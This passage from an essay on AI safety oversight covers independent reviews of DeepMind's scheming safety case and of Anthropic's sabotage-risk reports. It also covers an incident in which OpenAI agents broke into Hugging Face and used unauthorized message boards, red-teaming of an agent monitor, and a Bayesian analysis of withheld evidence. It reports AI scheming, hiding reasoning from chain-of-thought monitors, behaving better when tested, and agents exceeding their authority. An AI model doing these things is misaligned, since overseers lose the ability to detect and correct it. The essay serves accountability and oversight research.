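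Anthropic made a more specific proposal in June. Its policy framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, would require developers of advanced models to work with independent evaluators. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would then publish a review covering whether the report's information was adequate, how rigorous its analysis was and whether the evaluator disagreed with its main claims.

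The review would also address "the appropriateness and materiality of any redactions" in the developer's public report. Illinois has no such check. Readers would learn whether an informed outsider thought a redaction hid something important. The evaluator would have to explain this without revealing the redacted passage, which should usually be possible. For example, it could write that the developer had removed the results of two biological tests and that one of them weakened the report's conclusion.

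Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators to copy, retain or disclose confidential information but would otherwise generally let them publish, including any concerns about how the developer treated them. Like the Illinois restrictions on notes, the ban on retaining material may leave an evaluator without the evidence it needs to defend its review later. None of the American statutes guarantees as much freedom to publish, and evaluators have already had disputes with developers over that freedom.

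## What outside reviewers of AI developers have seen and published

Outside reviews of frontier AI developers have mostly depended on voluntary arrangements, so the developers have had considerable influence over what reviewers could see and publish. One team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case almost entirely from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has read unpublished material at Anthropic and OpenAI on terms that gave the companies some control over its reports. In September 2026 both companies promised outside evaluators deeper access, and a dispute followed over who would decide what the evaluators could publish.

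### Six reviewers and a public document

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. The reviewers relied on published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper.

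DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and the stealth of a highly skilled human. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The conclusion that the model is safe in this respect therefore depends on whether severe harm requires both abilities and whether failing a set of tests shows that a model lacks an ability.

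The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change a conclusion. They first read the case separately and listed their own concerns, to avoid groupthink. They then checked its logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that parts of the safety case were unjustified. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's confirmation bias. Filings with regulators often have no one in this opposing role.

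Two of the reviewers weighed the test results by asking whether each body of evidence would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They answered with five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than likelihood ratios, because they thought the numbers would be too subjective and that the tests overlapped too much.

The stealth tests gave moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it would lack such stealth in actual use. The situational awareness tests likewise gave moderate confirmation of the narrow claim and weak confirmation of the broader one. The invented biosecurity letter has the same gap between the volunteers' results and what real attackers could do.

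The two reviewers who did the grading found the process valuable but the grades "not directly useful". Readers should treat the grades as reasoned opinions and look mainly at the objections behind them.

### The basis for "expert consensus"

Two of those objections concern the basis of DeepMind's claims. DeepMind claimed that harm requires situational awareness, labelled its support for this "expert consensus", and cited two works, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues. Barrett and colleagues found that the cited literature supports at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The literature does not establish that a "basic" level is the minimum a model needs to cause severe harm.

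Even if both works had made the stronger claim, they would have shown only their own authors' views. To establish a consensus, a developer would need to show which experts it had counted and how many disagreed. The reviewers could find the problem because DeepMind had named its sources, much as the patent judges in *CUB* could check an expert's reading of an earlier patent.

DeepMind also claimed that people working under its normal oversight could not cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". A threat model is a systematic account of how someone or something could cause harm. The reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or case study in the paper. The closest thing was a short paragraph, which they called an "intuitive analogy", asserting that oversight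 had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.

The reviewers then looked for counter-examples and found two incidents that caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

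CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss fell short of the $1 billion that the reviewers had chosen as one threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a disastrous change, but not how often a deliberate attempt to get one past them would succeed. Still, DeepMind had claimed that such people *cannot* cause severe harm, and a single good counterexample is enough to return the burden of proof to the company.

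The reviewers had to choose a threshold because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to release the tests.

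Because the reviewers worked from public documents, they also could not tell whether missing work had never been done or just not been published. DeepMind may have had a full threat model and hazard analysis that it did not publish. The reviewers therefore want developers to say when they are withholding evidence and to explain its role in the argument. Relying on public sources does make this the easiest of the reviews for a reader to check, because anyone can compare DeepMind's labels with the works it cites.

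### METR's questions to Anthropic

Anthropic writes reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The first covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR spent about two months reviewing it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal review. It also shared sample data from earlier tests of model behaviour, and the evidence it used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

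METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalized the model during training for writing down misaligned reasoning. Models like Opus 4 reason in a written chain of thought, which people and software can monitor for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalizes suspicious passages, the model may learn to leave them out without behaving any better.

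Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. METR's request for details led the company to investigate further, and it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. Reading the file would not have been enough to find that evidence, because Anthropic itself had not found it when it first answered.

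METR also wanted to know whether employees would give the same answers as their employer. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak support for a long list of technical answers. But METR disclosed that it had done only one, and that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training, so readers can discount its conclusions accordingly.

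METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might still do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in the chain of thought.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR assessed how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced secrecy and transparency reasonably, and whether the removed passages mattered to METR's disagreements. METR judged the redactions small and justified. It also identified the redactions that affected its assessment, which concerned the increase in training compute for Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. Readers therefore know that METR's agreement partly depends on redacted information.

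METR published the checklist questions but not Anthropic's answers. Anthropic checked the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR considered this check reasonable because it had received sensitive material. It understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks and would not approve the conclusions.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. Readers of the published version therefore cannot see everything METR originally objected to.

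### Sixteen employees and a change of mind

METR handled this better in its next review, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent it a report on 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March, and METR published a separate review of each. METR (2026) recommends the first review because it covers the original report. The second review drops two significant issues and six minor ones, and an appendix lists them.

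METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". But METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims it graded. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR thought the model might recognize a test as artificial and behave better for that reason, and that Anthropic had not examined this possibility in enough depth.

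METR also objected to how Anthropic had used expert opinion. Anthropic cited a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence that the model's autonomous abilities were limited. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. According to the system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with a model, three of the 16 had originally considered this likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

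METR thought the follow-up might have pressured the five respondents, but it could not tell how much without a fuller description. These respondents may also have misunderstood the question at first. Either way, "0 of 16" and "5 of 16 before a follow-up" give very different impressions of how far the experts agreed. The useful data were already public, and anyone with the system card could have found the discrepancy. METR's contribution was to compare the two documents, and it recommended that Anthropic replace the survey with more rigorous tests.

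Access to unpublished information had mixed effects on METR's confidence. Anthropic had reported high scores on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the scores implied. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to do this, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

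METR also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

The public version of Anthropic's report had five redactions, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in another redacted passage with little downside. Overall, METR accepted the redactions and said they had not greatly influenced its conclusions.

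Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review but did not use it. METR rephrased only one minor issue, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic's willingness to publish such a critical review counts in its favour. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so this case does not show what Anthropic would have done if METR had called the model dangerous.

A veto also limits what readers can learn from published reviews, because the most damaging ones may never appear. METR faced a similar problem in a pilot with several companies in early 2026. Any participant could leave without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participants could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly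 relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR called the terms a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, in which companies had reviewed and approved certain reports, but acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work on their own for long periods) broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two employees of the AI safety nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another such nonprofit, investigate how the agents had behaved. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the beginning of METR's post.

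Greenblatt (2026) reports in his post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and could talk to OpenAI staff. They took no payment from OpenAI. That removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

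The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. An accurate account of the agreed week could therefore still give readers a poor idea of how long the problem had lasted. Greenblatt avoids this by listing the exclusions and mentioning the events outside that period.

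OpenAI published a separate report, based partly on the outside investigation. The investigators did not see that report beforehand or verify its claims, so their work does not count as an endorsement of it. The investigators begin their own post by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is useful, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

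### Who decides what evaluators publish

The next step was to place evaluators inside the companies for longer periods. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that OpenAI would also expand outsiders' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Reuters reported in mid-October that the two companies then tried to obtain significant control over what the evaluators could publish. They were worried about leaks of trade secrets, and the worry had some basis. METR (2026) had disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believed that they had reached no sensitive information. However, a company can protect its secrets by removing them from a report, without having a right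 to block the evaluator's conclusions.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced terms that met much of the proposal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | Whether they need approval to publish | Evaluator named at this level |
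|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined question | Yes | SecureBio |
| Second | More of the company's information | No, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Systems open to employees, with some exclusions | No, but Anthropic can redact | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions within narrow definitions, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. In the March review, METR had hoped to move from a general veto towards this kind of limited check.

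Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some of the company's safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company will give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in any company they assess. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence.

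SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is the closest real counterpart to the firm behind the invented letter, and it has the weakest of the three levels of publication rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. Caution about weapons-related details is reasonable, but the approval requirement also lets Anthropic block criticism that would not help anyone build a weapon, such as "the tests were too easy to support the conclusion".

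Anthropic does not show even METR its customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (internal design) of its models. Withholding the architecture could be a serious limitation. One question on the 2025 checklist was whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between the words it produced, because a model that does most of its thinking there can hide it from anyone reading the chain of thought. Anthropic could answer such questions without revealing its designs, as it did in 2025, but METR would then have to trust the answers.

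### "Less than two" or "roughly two"

METR's review of another part of the August report shows what a reader may miss without an outside evaluator. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

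METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. Anthropic's wording was still consistent with its central estimate, so it omitted useful detail but was not false. Even a careful reader of the public text could not have noticed the omission, but METR could reveal it because it had read both versions and was able to publish the figure.

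### OpenAI's pilot and the three dismissals

OpenAI also brought in evaluators for a pilot. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Some secrecy makes sense, because describing an unrepaired weakness could help somebody exploit it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would soon announce continuing collaborations with several organizations.

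By then OpenAI was in a public argument about its employees' contacts with evaluators. It had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. All three had been raising safety concerns within OpenAI and feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working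 with outside evaluators.

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had dismissed the three researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a further OpenAI statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. It repeated its commitment to third-party evaluators and said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued cooperation with outside researchers.

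The Journal's account gives some context for OpenAI's suspicions but does not confirm them. The company believed that the three researchers had leaked details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear. People use that setting for privacy and other innocent reasons, but it may also have erased the best evidence for either side. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders have very little data for judging between the company's firm conclusion and the researchers' firm denial.

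The dispute matters for future reviews even if OpenAI was right about the three. METR's review of Opus 4 depended on Anthropic's staff answering follow-up questions, and METR's October proposal asked for private interviews. OpenAI's employees now know that a colleague whose job included talking to METR says he lost that job because of those conversations. Unless OpenAI explains clearly what its staff may tell evaluators, some of them will probably say less next time.

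## How far missing data should lower an attestation's weight

How far a reader should discount METR's first Anthropic review for including only one employee interview is partly a matter of probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, has a convenient form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the reader sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change the reader's odds.

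### The biosecurity letter in numbers

Suppose that before reading the biosecurity letter, a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, meaning that it would give novices meaningful help towards a weapon. The odds that it is safe are then 9 to 1. Suppose also that a sound assessor, who uses suitable tasks and analyses the results properly, clears 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. These figures and those in the calculations below are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

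A favourable letter from a sound assessor has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. The posterior odds that the model is safe are 85.5 to 1, which leaves about a 1.2% chance that it is unsafe. Equivalently, out of 1,000 such models, the assessor would clear 855 of the 900 safe ones and 10 of the 100 unsafe ones, so 10 of the 865 cleared models would be unsafe.

But the regulator can't tell from two pages whether the assessment was sound. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it was, and that an unsound assessment clears 95% of models, safe or unsafe. An unsafe model now has a 52.5% chance of getting a favourable letter (half of 10% plus half of 95%), while a safe model still has a 95% chance. The ratio falls to about 1.8, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 5.8%.

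| Regulator's confidence that the assessment was sound | Likelihood ratio of a favourable letter | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 5.1 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 3.5 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 25% | 1.3 | 7.9% |
| 0% | 1.0 | 10% |

Small doubts about whether an assessment is sound matter a lot. If one assessment in ten is unsound, the unsound ones wrongly clear 95 of every 1,000 unsafe models, more than the 90 that all the sound ones wrongly clear. This is why the ratio drops by almost half between the first two rows.

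The 5.8% is an average of two possibilities. If the firm disclosed its data and the regulator could tell from them whether the assessment was sound, the chance would become either 1.2% (with 48% probability) or 10%. A regulator who accepts a chance of up to 3% has to reject the letter at 5.8%, but could accept it almost half the time after seeing the data. Discounting the letter therefore protects the public but disadvantages developers whose assessors did good work, and those developers have the most to gain from disclosure.

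### Five assessments, one letter

Suppose the regulator knows that the assessment was sound, but the developer commissioned five independent assessments and filed one favourable result. If the model is unsafe, each assessor has a 90% chance of catching the danger, so the chance that all five catch it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The developer therefore has a 41% chance of getting at least one favourable letter for an unsafe model, and is almost certain to get one for a safe model. This makes a favourable letter about 2.4 times as likely if the model is safe, and leaves a 4.4% chance that the model is unsafe. A regulator who believed that there had been only one assessment would put that chance at 1.2%.

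Nobody in this example has lied or done poor work. The regulator would be misled about the risk even if the filed letter included every task, score and exclusion. Requiring experts to disclose the basis of their opinions therefore does nothing about selective filing unless the rule also covers opinions the developer did not file.

The four missing reports can matter far more than the one in the file. An unsafe model is 18 times as likely as a safe one to receive an unfavourable report (90% versus 5%). The regulator would have the same letter whether the other four reports were all favourable or all unfavourable, but the chance that the model is unsafe would be about one in 700,000 in the first case and above 99.9% in the second.

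The developer could also stop each assessment as soon as the early results looked bad, so that nobody ever wrote an unfavourable report. A duty to file all finished reports would miss this. With ten attempts the ratio of a single favourable letter falls to 1.5, and with 20 it falls to 1.1. The regulator therefore needs to know about every assessment the developer started, including those it abandoned. Some will have ended for innocent reasons, such as when the firm could not recruit enough volunteers or the developer replaced the model. A short explanation and the partial results would usually let the regulator judge each case.

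Doubts about soundness and selection lower an attestation's weight much more together than separately. If the developer commissioned five assessments and each had a 50% chance of being unsound, it would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one favourable letter for an unsafe model. The letter's likelihood ratio would be about 1.02, so the chance that the model is unsafe would fall only from 10% to 9.8%.

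Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a commercial version of selective filing. A salesman has a fixed number of facts about a product, and the buyer has time to consider only some of them. Milgrom shows that in one equilibrium (a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the salesman always reports the most favourable facts. The buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported.

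Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer knows how many facts there are, which protects the buyer, but the regulator usually does not know how many assessments the developer commissioned. Milgrom calls a model in which nobody can verify the number a promising extension, but does not work it out.

### When assessors share a mistake

The one in 700,000 figure assumes that the five assessors make mistakes independently. But they may use the same published tasks, recruit similar volunteers or follow the same instructions from the developer. The model might also recognize that it is being tested and hide its abilities from all of them.

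Suppose half of each assessor's 10% error rate comes from a shared cause, so that all the assessors wrongly pass 5% of unsafe models. Four more assessors would then add little to the first, because five favourable reports would have a likelihood ratio of about 15 instead of 77,000. The chance that the model is unsafe would be about one in 140.

Shared mistakes also make selective filing less harmful. If all five assessors always reached the same conclusion, the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them, and the ratio of its one letter would return to 9.5. A regulator who learns that a developer hired five firms therefore needs to know how much their methods overlapped.

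Overlap was one reason the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case gave verbal grades instead of likelihood ratios. Another, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, was that the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use. A precise formula for combining test results would not have settled either question. The same is true of the biosecurity letter, since no formula can determine whether the regulator should be 50% or 80% confident in the firm. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing the effects of different gaps in the evidence than for deciding whether to approve a model.

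### Why silence can be bad news

The firm chose to withhold its data, and that choice may itself be evidence. The calculations so far leave this out because they treat missing data as an accident. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why the choice matters with an example about boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as he likes.

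If a seller says that a box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer assumes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by giving the exact number, a result economists call unravelling.

Milgrom reaches the same result and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He meant such models to cover regulated firms trying to influence a regulator, as well as salesmen. On this theory, a biosecurity firm with reassuring scores would show them, so the regulator should assume the hidden scores are as bad as the letter's wording allows. Justice Gorsuch drew a similar inference from the expert's refusal in *Biestek*.

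The theory works only for statements that somebody can easily check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" is too vague. "No meaningful help" is vague in the same way. The firm could make it checkable by stating beforehand how large a difference between the two groups would count as meaningful.

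Grossman also considers products whose quality is too expensive to verify. A car maker can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe, and buyers can distrust a maker who offers less than full cover. A developer could promise to compensate the victims of any attack its model helped someone carry out. This would be a poor substitute for data, because attacks may be so rare that even the developer of an unsafe model would not expect to pay, and so destructive that it could not afford to.

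### Honest reasons to say nothing

Unravelling depends on disclosure being free. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) outlines a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a cost and managers reveal only information above a certain quality. Suppose firms' results range evenly from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs a firm the equivalent of 20 points. Firms with results below 40 then stay silent. A firm at exactly 40 would be left with 20 after disclosing, which is also the average result of the silent firms. A reader who assumed that every silent firm had scored 0 would be too harsh.

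According to Richardson (2001), Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* found that the higher the cost of disclosure, the more favorable information must be before a firm discloses it. Verrecchia later found that this threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because a firm then loses more by withholding it. A biosecurity firm that ran a trial with 1,000 participants should therefore face more suspicion for withholding the scores than one that ran a trial with 40.

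A firm may have a legitimate reason to keep data secret, but the strength of that reason depends on who would see the data. The public can therefore infer very little about the results from a firm's refusal to publish dangerous laboratory tasks, but the regulator has more reason to suspect bad results if the firm refuses to show the tasks even to a cleared official.

The reader also may not know whether the data exist. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information and investors cannot tell, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

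If the scale is again 0 to 100, there are no disclosure costs and a firm has a 50% chance of having no data, every firm with a result below about 41 would stay silent, and a sensible reader would value a silent firm at about 41. If the chance of having no data were only 10%, both figures would fall to about 24. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive and who announces good results but not bad ones. Buyers rate a poor product slightly higher than it deserves, because silence might only mean that the test was inconclusive.

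The biosecurity firm cannot use this excuse for its scores, since the letter confirms that a trial took place. The developer can still use it for any other assessments it commissioned, because a regulator who does not know whether those exist cannot infer much from the developer's silence about them. If the developer had to sign a statement listing every assessment it had started, it could no longer hide a bad one without lying.

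### Do people distrust silence enough?

Even where the theory's conditions hold, readers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or withhold it, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high.

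If the game unravelled completely, senders would hide only the number 1, and guessers would guess 1 when a sender stayed silent. If senders hid every 1 and 2 and showed the rest, the best guess after silence would be 1.5. A guesser who inferred nothing from silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers.

Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs, so the mistake was in what they believed senders were hiding. Senders' beliefs about how guessers would respond, by contrast, were accurate on average, and how much senders withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

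An experienced official should be more suspicious of missing data than a player in a simple game, but would get very little feedback. If a developer hides a bad result and its unsafe model happens not to cause a disaster, the official may never learn that the missing result was a warning sign. The developer, meanwhile, learns after each filing how much it can leave out. This is a good reason for a written rule that tells officials to discount letters that don't explain missing data, even though a perfect reasoner would not need it.

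### Exclude, presume or judge each case

Excluding the letter gives it a ratio of exactly 1, as the Australian High Court in effect did with the dust estimate in *Dasreef*. This makes sense if readers tend to trust experts too much and can't correct for it. It also gives experts the clearest incentive to explain themselves. In the example, the regulator loses little by ignoring the letter, because a 3% limit would rule out the model at either 5.8% or 10%.

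Exclusion does more damage when a safety case contains several weak pieces of evidence. Three independent letters, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of safety, would together lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 2%. A regulator who excluded all three would leave the estimate at 10%. Exclusion is also hard to carry out when the official making the decision has already read the letter.

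Treating all attestations with missing data alike would do the most harm to warnings. Suppose a sound assessor reports unfavourably on 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, while an unsound assessor reports unfavourably on 5% of models, whether safe or not. If the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the assessment was sound, an unexplained warning would raise the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to 51%. The warning remains strong evidence because careless assessors in this example seldom issue one, whereas the same doubt removes nearly all the value of a favourable letter.

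That result depends on careless assessors leaning towards approval, which is plausible when the developer pays them. A rival's consultant might lean towards rejection. If an unsound assessor condemned 95% of models regardless, the warning would raise the chance only to 17%, which would still be enough to justify asking for the data.

A presumption of little weight, such as the one in 37 CFR 42.65, keeps the letter in the file and lets the expert increase its weight by explaining it. The calculation that combined unsound work with selective filing strongly supports this rule. If a regulator knows neither how good the assessment was nor how many others there were, the letter provides almost no evidence, so "little or no weight" is accurate. The presumption also puts the burden on the side that holds the data.

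The presumption, like the EPA's short-lived rule, is too harsh on research such as the Harvard air pollution study, whose confidential records a trusted outside team had already checked.

The alternative is to judge each case separately, as the Supreme Court preferred in *Biestek*. In principle this is the most accurate method, because the regulator can consider why the data are missing, whether an outsider has seen them and how good the expert's earlier work was. Suppose inspectors had checked a random sample of the biosecurity firm's past files and found almost all of them sound. The regulator might then reasonably be 90% confident in the new assessment, and the chance that the model is unsafe would fall from 5.8% to 2.1%, even if nobody disclosed any scores.

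A record of past approvals is worth much less than a record of checked work on similar questions. If each unsafe model had only a 1% chance of causing a visible disaster while in use, an assessor who had wrongly cleared 30 of them would still have a 74% chance of a record with no visible disasters. Experience in another field may not carry over, as Basden's estimate in *Dasreef* shows. Few AI assessors can have built up a record of checked work, because outsiders rarely get to examine their files.

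Case-by-case judgement also demands the most of officials. An agency with few biologists and a deadline may give a famous firm the benefit of the doubt, and the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many readers would be too generous. Officials could also apply case-by-case judgement selectively, as with the 2025 executive order on science.

The presumption is the best of the three rules for a favourable letter that the developer paid for, provided that the developer can rebut it by showing the data to the regulator or a trusted outsider. Regulators should judge warnings and independent studies with confidential participants case by case, since a fixed discount could lead them to overlook evidence of real danger. Exclusion is most defensible when the regulator has offered to read the data in secure conditions and the developer still refuses without a good reason.

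## Designing a disclosure rule for AI safety evidence

A presumption of little weight is fair only if experts can know in advance what they must disclose to overcome it. No published proposal covers everything an AI safety case needs. Voluntary standards exist for reporting some tests, the AI industry has a scheme for deciding who may see biological results, and a group of researchers has proposed levels of audit. The rule below combines these with the patent office's questions about tests. Features without a named source are suggestions that no legislature or standards body has adopted.

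The rule specifies what the expert must disclose, who receives it, what happens if something is missing, and how much more the developer must show as the stakes rise.

### Five questions about an AI evaluation

The patent rule's five requirements for technical tests, in 37 CFR 42.65(b), adapt readily to an AI evaluation. The assessor would answer these questions:

1. Why this test? The assessor names the claim in the safety case that the test supports and the kind of attacker or failure it concerns. The assessor also gives the result that would have counted against the claim, and the date of that decision.
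2. How did the assessor run it? The answer covers the exact model version, the safeguards in operation, the choice of tasks and participants, the tools available, and the hours spent on elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full abilities.
3. How do the data lead to the conclusion? The assessor supplies the raw scores, every exclusion with its reason, the statistical uncertainty, and the assumptions that connect the test to the real world.
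4. What do other specialists think of the test? This includes how trained people and novices perform on the same tasks, known criticisms of the method, and any dissent within the assessor's team.
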